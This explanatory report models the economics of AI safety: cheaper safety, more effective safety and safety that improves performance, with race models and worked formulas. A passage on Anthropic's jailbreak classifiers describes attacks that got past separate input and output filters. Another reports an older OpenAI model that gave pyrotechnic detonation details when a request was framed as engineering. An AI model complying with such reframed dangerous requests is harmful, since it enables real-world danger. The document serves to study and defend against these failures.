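# Three kinds of AI safety progress: cheaper safety, more effective safety, and safety that improves performance

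## Safety, performance and the price of safety

AI safety research looks for ways to build and run AI systems without serious harm. Its results have little effect until the companies that build these systems use them, and those companies also have to please customers and stay ahead of rivals. A new safety technique can make a precaution that a company could already take cheaper, provide a level of protection that no company could previously get however much it spent, or improve both the product and its safety. What the company does next, and whether the world ends up safer, depends a good deal on which of these the technique does.

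The *safety level* of a system is the probability that it causes no disaster once a company has developed or deployed it. A safety level of 0.99 means a 1% chance of disaster. Developers can't measure this probability directly, so they measure proxies, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. *Performance*, or capability, is the system's ability to do things that make its developer money or give it a lead over competitors.

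### What safety costs

Safety and performance compete most plainly for computing power, or "compute". Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model this conflict mathematically in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between improving performance and making the system safe. The model also allows safety to become more expensive as performance rises, since a more capable system may be harder to keep safe.

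Safety continues to require compute after training. OpenAI monitors its flagship model, *Astra*, for misbehaviour when it uses tools such as a web browser. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites OpenAI as saying that this monitoring takes significant compute.

Other losses from safety work are harder to measure in money. Engineers who design safety tests have less time to build features. A model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and customers notice. Safety work also takes time. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives the example of a precaution as burdensome as slowing all of a developer's work by 20 percent. In the extreme case, the developer declines to train or release a model at all. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, sorted such losses by performance,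 cost and date, meaning that a safe system can do less than its unsafe rival, cost more, or arrive later.

Developers bear the costs of safety measures, while much of the harm these measures prevent would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason companies may invest less in safety than society would want, particularly when a harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

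### The safety tax

In a 2019 talk on current work in AI alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano called these costs the *alignment tax*, also known as the *safety tax*. By an aligned system, he meant one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The tax is what a developer gives up to have such a system instead of an otherwise equivalent unaligned one. The word "tax" is slightly misleading because the cost includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money, as *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, explains.

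Suppose a company could build an unsafe assistant for $100 million and release it in March. A safe version would cost $108 million, come out in May and refuse a few requests that customers would have paid for. The safety tax is the extra $8 million, the two-month delay and the lost sales combined.

The LessWrong entry describes two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none. The real tax probably falls in between, according to the entry.

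Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that reason step by step, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after that training. This definition makes the tax easy to measure, but it leaves out delay, staff time and the cost of any later monitoring. Even under this definition, a loss is not certain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, finds that studies of the trade-off measure quite different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

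Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get companies and governments to accept it. The other is to reduce it through research, either by improving algorithms that are easy to align until they can compete, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use.

How long a developer must keep spending on safety depends on the problem. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts problems that one solution more or less settles, such as building with fire-resistant materials, with problems like computer security, where each advance in the technology creates new ways to attack it. Many problems are probably a mix of the two and require a lot of spending early on and a smaller amount permanently.

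### A curve of cost and safety

A graph of safety against cost makes it easier to see what research can change. The horizontal axis shows cost, with everything in the safety tax converted into money, and the vertical axis shows the safety level. For a system of a given capability, a curve shows the highest safety level that present techniques can deliver at each cost. It starts at the level the system has with no precautions. It usually climbs fast while cheap precautions remain, then flattens as each further improvement costs more than the last. Its top is the *safety ceiling*, written *M*, which is the highest safety level that present techniques can reach at any price.

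Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* plots a closely related curve, which shows the best achievable performance at each level of safety. Both curves are frontiers, so a developer who spends badly ends up below them and no developer can get above them.

Research can shift the trade-off curve between safety and performance, whereas persuading a developer to accept a higher safety tax only moves that developer along it. Redwood Research makes the same distinction between a bigger "safety budget" and better "safety tech". It also warns that this model fails when developers don't choose safeguards efficiently. A company that adopts safeguards to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff will choose the ones that satisfy them, and those may provide little protection for the resources they use.

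Each of the three kinds of progress changes the curve in a different way. Suppose an assistant has a safety level of 0.95 with no precautions, raising it to 0.99 costs $20 million, and the highest achievable level is 0.995.

- A *cost reduction* moves the curve towards lower cost and leaves its top where it was. The 0.99 that cost $20 million now costs $10 million, although the developer may respond by building something riskier.
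- An *effectiveness gain* raises the top. The ceiling goes from 0.995 to 0.999, perhaps at great expense, and the cheaper stretch of the curve need not move at all.
- *Performance-enhancing safety* pushes part of the curve to the left of zero. Reaching 0.97 now earns the company $5 million on balance, because the better product brings in more than the precaution costs. A developer with no interest in safety would still go that far.

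No published work seems to name these three kinds of progress as a set, and this report combines distinctions that others drew separately. Christiano's "lowering the tax" and Redwood Research's "safety tech" each cover more than one kind. Jensen and colleagues already include the idea of a safety tax at or below zero. Their model allows the tax to be small or absent where customers will only buy a safe product, such as a self-driving car. One technique can also combine several kinds of progress by shifting the curve in several ways at once.

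### Harmful requests to a chatbot

Jailbreaks are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, for example to get help with a chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two generations of defences against jailbreaks of Claude, the company's chatbot. The first used classifiers, which are models that sort text into harmful and harmless. One read the user's messages and another read Claude's replies. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but raised compute costs by 23.7 percent and added 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless questions that Claude refused.

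Some attacks still worked because the harm was clear only when the question and answer were read together. Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. Successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half, while compute rose by 50 percent. This looks like a gain in effectiveness, because the new classifier stops attacks that the earlier ones missed. Proving that it can reach a level of safety the old design can't would require testing the old design with far more compute. But the old classifiers missed these attacks because they checked the question and answer separately, and more compute alone would probably not have fixed that.

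The next changes reduced the compute overhead. A *probe* now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. It reads the internal calculations Claude already makes while writing a reply, so it needs almost no extra compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a fortyfold cut in compute compared with using the whole-exchange classifier alone. Anthropic puts the final overhead at about 1 percent on traffic to one of its models, and refusals of harmless questions at 0.05 percent over a month on another. The compute figures roughly agree if the 50 percent rise was relative to the first filter's overhead, since 23.7 percent times 1.5 is about 36 percent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 percent. This step mainly reduced compute, but the probe also caught some attacks that the larger classifier missed.

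These results are from a company's tests of its own product, from early 2026, but the testing was extensive. It involved over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. The tests also measure blocked jailbreaks rather than the probability of avoiding a disaster.

A change in how OpenAI trained GPT-5 is an example of the third kind of progress, safety that improves performance. OpenAI previously taught its models either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. This made the models easy to fool and needlessly unhelpful. An older OpenAI model gave full technical details on setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question sounded suspicious.

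The new training judges the answer instead. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a serious breach of the safety rules to 1 for full compliance. Another, *h*, rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together:

$$r = h \times s$$

The reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. With invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions might get 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and general guidance with a pointer to professional standards 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the rules.

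Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In the controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer on prompts with both innocent and harmful uses, and left them about as safe on plainly malicious ones. In both comparisons, the remaining failures were less severe and helpfulness rose substantially, so a company would want the method for commercial reasons alone.

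However, the experiment compares the new method with refusal training. A model with no safety training would answer some questions that GPT-5 will not, and some of the people asking would be paying customers. So the price of safety was below zero for the change from refusal training to the new method, but the experiment does not show whether it is below zero for safety training as a whole.

### Races between developers

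So far the developer has been alone. A *race model* is a mathematical description of several developers competing to build a powerful technology first, in which each can gain speed by taking more risk. The usual starting point is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that reappeared in the journal *AI and Society* as *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, the highest score wins, and the winner's project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A number *e*, for enmity, says how much a team minds losing to another: at 0 it is indifferent, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The authors then look for the *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team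 gains by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety, *s* = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2. More rivals and more hostility mean more danger, and the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities.

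This model represents the price of safety only indirectly. Full precaution always lowers a team's score by one point, and that point matters less when *μ* is larger because the teams' capabilities are spread further apart. Jensen and colleagues explicitly modelled the compute that safety requires, so a modeller can study how a race changes when safety requires more or less of it.

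## The three kinds in one worked model

The effect of each kind of progress is easiest to see with a single developer with no rivals. The developer has already decided how capable its system will be and only has to choose how much to spend on making it safe. The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Its parts come from the economics of computer security, where firms face a similar choice. One economist has used nearly the same curve to ask how much society should spend on AI risk.

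### What money buys

Let *x* be the amount the developer spends on safety. The safety level it gets in return is

$$s(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-ax})$$

*M* is the safety ceiling, which no amount of spending can exceed, and *a* measures how quickly safety approaches that ceiling as spending rises. Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72 (not the enmity in the race model). With *M* = 0.8 and *a* = 1, spending nothing gives a safety level of 0, one unit gives 0.51, two give 0.69 and three give 0.76.

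*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a reason to expect a curve of this sort. Lelarge treats protections as independent filters, so an attack's chance of getting past two of them is the product of its chances of getting past each. If each unit of money buys a filter that lets through 37 percent of the attacks that reach it, two units let through 14 percent and three let through 5 percent. AI safeguards may not be that independent. Anthropic's first pair of classifiers shared a blind spot, so some attacks got past both.

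The ceiling exists because there are some failures that no present technique can catch. Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of how much a firm should spend to protect its data has no such limit. Its returns diminish, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains, but a firm that spends enough can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as it likes. That is a strong assumption to make about AI, and *M* removes it.

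Now for the money coming in. The developer earns *V* if nothing goes wrong and loses all of it in a disaster, so on average it earns *V* times the safety level. Safety work may also improve the product. Each unit spent brings back *b* in extra revenue, which makes the real price of a unit 1 − *b*. At *b* = 0 customers don't care about the safety work, and at *b* = 0.5 they end up paying for half of it. Expected profit is then

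$$VM\,(1 - e^{-ax}) - (1-b)\,x$$

### The best amount to spend

The developer should keep spending until the next unit brings in no more than it costs. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to Gordon and Loeb's model, has managers ask whether spending another $1 million to protect a database would cut expected losses by more than $1 million.

In the AI model, a small extra unit of spending raises the safety level by *aMe*^(−*ax*). Multiplying by *V* turns that into money, and the cost is 1 − *b*. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

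$$aMV\,e^{-ax} = 1 - b$$

Dividing both sides by *aMV* gives

$$e^{-ax} = \frac{1-b}{aMV}$$

and taking logarithms and dividing by −*a* gives the spending:

$$x^* = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{aMV}{1-b}\right)$$

To find the safety level, put the expression for *e*^(−*ax*) back into the safety curve:

$$s^* = M\left(1 - \frac{1-b}{aMV}\right) = M - \frac{1-b}{aV}$$

So the developer stops short of the ceiling by (1 − *b*)/(*aV*). This gap gets smaller when a given amount of money buys more safety, when the product benefits more, or when the developer has more to lose. The gap doesn't depend on *M*, so raising the ceiling by 0.1 raises the developer's safety level by 0.1 too.

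The formulas apply only when *aMV* is greater than 1 − *b*. Otherwise even the first unit costs more than it brings in, and the developer spends nothing.

### Three changes side by side

Suppose *V* = 10, *a* = 1, *M* = 0.8 and *b* = 0. Then *aMV* is 8, the developer spends ln 8 = 2.08, and the safety level is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. Each table row below the starting point changes only one of these four values.

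| | Change | Spending on safety | Spending minus product gains | Safety level | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 4.92 |
| Cost reduction | *a* from 1 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 6.11 |
| Effectiveness gain | *M* from 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 5.80 |
| Performance-enhancing safety | *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 6.11 |

The cost reduction and the performance-enhancing change both end at a safety level of 0.75, but the first cuts spending by a third and the second raises it by a third. Someone judging the developer by its safety budget would think it had become conscientious after the performance-enhancing change and, mistakenly, careless after the cost reduction.

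The profits match as well, because both changes halve the developer's net cost of protection. After the cost reduction, the developer needs half as much safety work for the same result. With a partial product benefit of *b* = 0.5, it still needs all of the work, but customers pay for half of it. The difference matters more to safety researchers looking for jobs, because the second case requires twice as much safety work.

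The table doesn't show which kind of progress is best. Doubling *a* and raising *M* by an eighth can't usefully be treated as equal amounts of progress, and the effectiveness gain ranks first partly because of the numbers chosen.

The formula for *M* also slightly overstates the effectiveness gain, because a higher *M* raises the whole curve, including the early part, where safety is cheap. If the first unit of spending instead buys no more safety than before, *a* must fall to 0.89 as *M* rises to 0.9. The developer then spends 2.34 and reaches a safety level of 0.79, so spending and safety both still rise.

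How much each change matters depends on how much the developer has to lose, *V*. A developer with *V* = 100 already reaches 0.79. Doubling *a* adds only 0.005, while raising the ceiling to 0.9 brings it to 0.89. A developer with *V* = 1 spends nothing on safety, even with a ceiling of 0.9, but doubling *a* or setting *b* to 0.5 brings it to 0.30. In this model, higher ceilings do most for developers that are already near the ceiling, and cheaper or partly self-funding safety does most for those that would otherwise do little.

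A safety level of 0.70 means a 30 percent chance of disaster, and few companies would release a product on those terms. The numbers are easy to work with, but the same logic holds for more plausible ones. Take the assistant described earlier, which went from 0.95 to 0.99 for $20 million under a ceiling of 0.995. If *s*₀ is the level with no spending, the curve becomes

$$s(x) = s_0 + (M - s_0)(1 - e^{-ax})$$

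The formula for the best spending then has *M* − *s*₀ in place of *M*, and the formula for the final safety level stays the same. For the assistant, the fitted value of *a* is about 0.11 per million dollars, and a developer with about $1.8 billion to lose would stop at a safety level of 0.99. If research halves the cost of safety, the developer could stay at 0.99 for $10 million, but it does best to spend about $13 million and reach 0.9925. It keeps roughly two thirds of the saving and spends the rest on more safety.

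### When cheaper safety means more spending

Cheaper safety doesn't always shrink the budget. With *b* = 0, spending is ln(*aMV*)/*a*, and a larger *a* raises the top of this fraction as well as the bottom. The rate at which spending changes as *a* grows is

$$\frac{dx^*}{da} = \frac{1 - \ln(aMV)}{a^2}$$

This is positive while *aMV* is below *e*, about 2.72, and negative above it. With *MV* fixed at 8, the developer spends nothing until *a* passes 0.125. It spends 2.35 at *a* = 0.2 and a maximum of 2.94 at *a* = 0.34. Spending then falls to 2.08 at *a* = 1 and 0.44 at *a* = 10.

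When safety is expensive, the developer has bought little of it, so a price cut makes much more of it worth buying. Once the developer has bought most of the safety available, little is left to buy and it keeps the savings. The safety level rises as the cost falls, from 0.30 at *a* = 0.2 to 0.79 at *a* = 10, but no cost reduction raises it above 0.8.

The maximum of 2.94 is *MV*/*e*, or about 37 percent of *MV*. Gordon and Loeb found a similar limit for cybersecurity, where a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects without protection. Lelarge proved this for a broad class of curves, including the one used here. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the rule has exceptions for other curves. The rule sets only an upper limit, so it gives no reason to spend as much as 37 percent.

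The closest published relative of this model is in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what society should spend, so his decision-maker gives up consumption today to lower a one-time risk of extinction. The risk after spending *x* per person is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

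Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *N* is the number of people paying. *φ* corresponds to *M*, and *α* to *a*. Jones expresses *α* through a more intuitive number, the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of it removable, and values a life at $10 million. The best amount to spend on safety is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If only 20 percent of the risk is removable, the figure falls to 5.9 percent, and if 80 percent is, it rises to 20.8 percent. As spending becomes more effective, the best amount rises and then falls. It is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk, 15.8 percent if it would eliminate 50 percent, and 12.5 percent if it would eliminate 80 percent.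 The remaining risk falls throughout, from 0.93 to 0.67 to 0.57 percent.

These results match the pattern for the single developer, but they aren't independent evidence for it, since Jones chose the same kind of curve. He does show that the pattern holds when the money for safety comes out of people's consumption. In a third of the 10 million simulations in which he varied the assumptions, the optimal spending was zero. In those cases, the risk was small or very hard to reduce.

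### When safety pays for itself

At *b* = 1 the product benefit covers the whole cost of safety work, and above 1 the work makes money. The developer in the model then spends without limit, and its safety level rises towards *M* without passing it.

No real company would do this, because product gains run out. In a more realistic version, each of the first three units of spending brings back 1.5 and later units bring back nothing. The original developer, with *V* = 10, *a* = 1 and *M* = 0.8, now spends 3 instead of 2.08 and reaches 0.76. A developer that ignored the risk of disaster would also spend 3, because it would make a profit of 1.5. Neither would spend more than that. Getting closer to the ceiling of 0.8 requires the developer to have more to lose or safety to get cheaper.

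### What the model leaves out

Modelers can choose the shape of the curve, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of frontier AI development, uses a different one for safety research. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of effort that goes to safety. Quadrupling that share from its baseline therefore speeds up learning by only 50%.

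Square-root returns would change some of the results above. Suppose safety is *k*√*x* up to a hard ceiling of 0.8, and *V* is 10. The developer spends 2.25 at *k* = 0.3, 4 at *k* = 0.4 and 1 at *k* = 0.8, so spending still rises and then falls as safety gets cheaper. But every developer with anything to lose now spends something, because the first bit of spending is so productive.

Nobody knows the value of *a* either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The developer in our example knows all the model's numbers exactly. If it instead believed that a new technique had doubled *a* when *a* hadn't changed, it would cut its spending to 1.39 and its safety level would fall from 0.70 to 0.60.

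*V* covers only the developer's own losses. If a disaster would cost everyone a total of 100 but the developer only 10, the developer stops at 0.70, while the best level for society is 0.79. Jones considers the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient because of such effects on others. The developer also cares only about average profit. A more cautious company would not necessarily spend more on safety, because that spending leaves it poorer if the disaster happens anyway.

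The developer pays nothing for the research behind these changes. In this model, a better technique from outsiders raises the safety level, because it changes how much safety the next unit of spending buys. Extra safety work from outsiders doesn't raise it. If a foundation pays for one unit of safety work on the developer's system, the developer cuts its own spending from 2.08 to 1.08, and the safety level stays at 0.70. *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this *crowding out*.

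The model's biggest omission is the developer's choice of how capable a system to build. A developer with cheaper or better safety techniques may build something more powerful, and in the simplest model in *notes on risk compensation* this cancels the safety gain or even leaves the system less safe than before. Competition from rivals would push in the same direction. The safety levels in the table apply to a developer that keeps building the same system.

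## Four senses in which safety and performance are substitutes or complements

Two things are *substitutes* if more of one leads to less of the other, and *complements* if it leads to more. Whether safety and performance are one or the other affects what a developer does with a better safety technique, but the two words fit at least four different relations:

- In production, the question is whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute must give up performance to get more safety.
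- In the developer's aims, it is whether cheaper safety leads the developer to build something more capable.
- In safety spending, it is whether outsiders' research replaces the developer's own work or draws out more of it.
- Between rivals, it is whether one developer's restraint leads the others to more restraint or less.

The answers are independent enough that a single technique can make safety and performance substitutes in one sense and complements in another.

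### Production

To test the relation in production, fix the developer's compute and techniques, move a little compute from performance to safety, and see whether performance falls. The model by Jensen and colleagues gives this test an exact form. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it into *X*ₚ for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, which produce

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

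Here *s* is the odds of avoiding disaster, and the safety level, *s*/(1 + *s*), is the probability of avoiding it. Odds of 9, for example, give a safety level of 0.9. *A* and *B* measure how productive safety compute and performance compute are. Adding 1 percent more safety compute raises the odds by about *α* percent, and adding 1 percent more performance compute raises performance by about *β* percent. *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as it improves, with 1 percent more performance lowering the odds by about *θ* percent.

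With *A* = 10, *B* = 1, *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1, a developer that splits two units of compute evenly gets a performance of 1 and odds of 10, which is a safety level of 0.91. Safety and performance are substitutes in this example, because moving half a unit from performance to safety lowers performance to 0.71 and raises the safety level to 0.95.

Jensen and colleagues chose these power laws because neural network performance tends to scale with compute this way. They have much less evidence that safety does too, mainly results on a few benchmarks.

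Their first claim is that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. In their main example, *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is *θ* = 1.

With those values, doubling performance takes four times the performance compute. At *θ* = 1 it also halves the odds of avoiding disaster, and restoring them takes four times the safety compute, so the two budgets grow in step. At *θ* = 2 the developer needs sixteen times the safety compute, and at *θ* = 0.5 only twice as much. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

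$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}\,X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

Multiplying both budgets by *c* therefore multiplies the odds by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose compute becomes so expensive that every developer cuts both budgets to a quarter. At *θ* = 2 the odds double, at *θ* = 1 they stay the same, and at *θ* = 0.5 they fall by 29 percent. Real developers would also change how they split their compute, so this calculation explains the claim but doesn't prove it.

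Jensen and colleagues don't prove it either. They couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they wrote a program that updates each developer's best choice in turn until no developer wants to change. They ran it at many test points, concentrating on the values they thought most likely, and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. They describe the results as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

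*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that extra resources can raise or lower risk. In its model, more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at a critical market size. Beyond that size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. So whether extra resources raise or lower risk can depend on market structure as well as on the technical relation between safety and performance.

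Compute is an input to both safety and performance, so a lower compute price makes both cheaper. Jensen and colleagues' first claim is therefore not specifically about cheaper safety. In their model, the closest thing to a reduction in the cost of safety alone is a rise in *A*. With *α* = 0.5, doubling *A* lets a developer reach the same odds with a quarter of the safety compute. Treating a rise in *A* as cheaper safety is an interpretation, since none of their claims covers a rise in *A*, or a fall in *θ*, for every developer.

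A calculation with their equations shows that the difference matters. Take two identical developers with the values above and a compute price of 1, and suppose each would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. In equilibrium each has odds of about 10.5. Halving the price of compute doesn't change the odds, because *θ* is exactly on the dividing line. Doubling *A* raises them to 15.3. They would have reached 21 if the developers had kept their compute the same, but each cuts its safety compute by about a quarter and raises its performance compute by 40 percent.

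The model has no equivalent of more effective safety because it puts no upper limit on the odds of a safe outcome. With enough safety compute, a developer can raise those odds as high as it likes.

Performance-enhancing safety doesn't fit either, although a negative *θ* looks like the right place for it. With a negative *θ*, better performance makes a system safer, as it might if a more capable model were better at recognising an attack. Jensen and colleagues' example of a low or negative *θ* is the self-driving car. But there safety raises sales, so the influence runs from safety to performance. It needs its own term, for example

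$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}\,s^{\gamma}$$

where 1 percent better odds raise performance by about *γ* percent. With *γ* = 0.2 and *α* = *β* = 0.5, a developer that cared only about performance would still put a sixth of its compute into safety, because the share that maximises performance is *αγ*/(*αγ* + *β*). Up to a sixth, safety and performance are complements. After that they are substitutes again. A developer that wants both will always go at least that far, so the remaining choices it faces are trade-offs even when its safety techniques are good for the product.

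Extra safety work can displace current customer service instead of future capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If the extra safety compute comes from the customers' share, they lose service but new capabilities still arrive on time. In Gan's scenario, giving up 11.5 percent of customer services during the critical period, with the extra safety work done early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from another group's scenario.

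Taking compute from capability research slows it, but less than proportionally. In Gan's companion model of competing labs, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, halving the research share of compute from 50 to 25 percent lengthens an 18-month period to only 22.1 months. This is because research speed in the model grows only with the square root of compute, and a slower lab has more chips installed by the time it reaches each later stage.

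### The developer's aims

In terms of the developer's aims, safety and performance are complements if making safety cheaper or better leads the developer to choose a more capable system. Suppose a company can build a modest system with a 1 percent chance of disaster or an ambitious one with a 40 percent chance. The modest system earns 10 and the ambitious one earns 15, but either earns nothing after a disaster. The company builds the modest system because it earns 9.9 on average, compared with 9 for the ambitious one.

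A new technique then halves the chance of disaster for both systems. The modest system is now worth 9.95 and the ambitious one 12, so the company switches, and its risk of disaster rises from 1 to 20 percent. If a second technique halves the risks again, the company's risk falls this time, to 10 percent, because it has reached its capability limit and has no more ambitious system to switch to.

The words "substitute" and "complement" can mislead here. A shopper who sees tea and coffee as interchangeable buys less coffee when tea gets cheaper. But a developer that is quite willing to trade capability for safety responds to the technique in the example by choosing more capability and accepting less safety. The technique did little for the modest system, which was nearly safe already, and a lot for the ambitious one, so the step up to the ambitious system now sacrifices less safety. Predicting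 a developer's choice requires knowing which systems a technique makes safer, as well as what the developer wants.

Faster development can also offset only part of a safety gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a case in which safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If three competing labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise the share of compute spent on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster development offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Because the labs are racing each other, their response reflects both their own aims and pressure from rivals.

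### Outside research and the developer's own spending

Outside help can replace the developer's own safety work or make that work more worthwhile. If a foundation writes a set of safety tests that a company was going to write anyway for $5 million, the company can save the $5 million. If the foundation instead builds a tool that lets each tester find twice as many flaws, a company that thought testing was a waste of money may start hiring testers, while a company that had already found most of its flaws may lay off some of its testers. The same pattern appeared in the single-developer model.

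*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a provider that sells other firms access to its model. It assumes that these firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one and the provider already has a commercial reason to invest in safety. Subsidies tied to the provider's own safety work raise both that investment and profits. Audits and fines also raise investment and don't require public money, but they cut the profits from using the model and may slow its adoption.

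Outside safety research displaces the least developer research where developers do little of their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably such a case, because the costs come first and much of the benefit goes to others. This is the usual argument for public grants. If this is right, a grant for exploratory work would crowd out little private spending, although the results might still lead a developer to spend less on its existing safeguards.

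Outside progress can also make slowing capability research a better form of caution than adding safety compute. Gan finds that when much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, extra safety compute helps relatively little, while slowing capability research gives that progress time to happen.

### Restraint between rivals

Whether restraint by rival developers is a substitute or a complement depends on how the others respond when one becomes more cautious. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, it is a complement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a firm that cuts its safety to improve its chance of winning encourages its competitors to do the same.

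*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* derives a more precise condition. There are *N* labs starting out level. Each keeps a business worth *B* if no catastrophe happens, and the winner also gets a prize *Π*. When one lab slows a little, the others slow too if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so any prize makes restraint a complement. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times *B*, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times.

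When one lab holds back, every other lab becomes more likely to win. If there are only two labs, the other becomes the favourite, so another month of lead adds less to its odds, and it has more to lose. With many labs, each still has only a small chance of winning, and when a lab's odds are low, improving them makes another month of lead worth more.

Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times *B*, so the other labs don't respond to a small act of restraint, but they respond somewhat to a larger one. If one lab almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three almost stopped, the chance would fall to 6 percent.

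Firms' release dates can also be substitutes or complements. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a system now or test it first. A firm that waits while its rival releases ends up with less than half the market, but it learns whether the rival's system was safe, which is informative because systems built on similar foundations tend to share faults. If the firm would learn more from its own tests than from the rival's release, an early release by the rival makes it more inclined to release early too. If its tests are poor, it may prefer to wait and let the rival take the risk.

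A developer's position in the race also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a pattern in which the firm that is behind always races, even when the leader pauses. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

People behaved somewhat similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experiment was a simplified game, so it is better evidence of how people react to competition than of what a large company with lawyers and a board would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that governments will face a sharper conflict between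 speed and safety when they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

Jensen and colleagues' remaining claims show how help for one developer affects another's safety. They consider a subsidy that makes compute cheaper for one of two developers:

- A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as one likes, because the other developer can no longer compete and the subsidised one can afford to concentrate on safety. This assumes that a disaster costs the developers something and that the prize doesn't grow with performance. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely.
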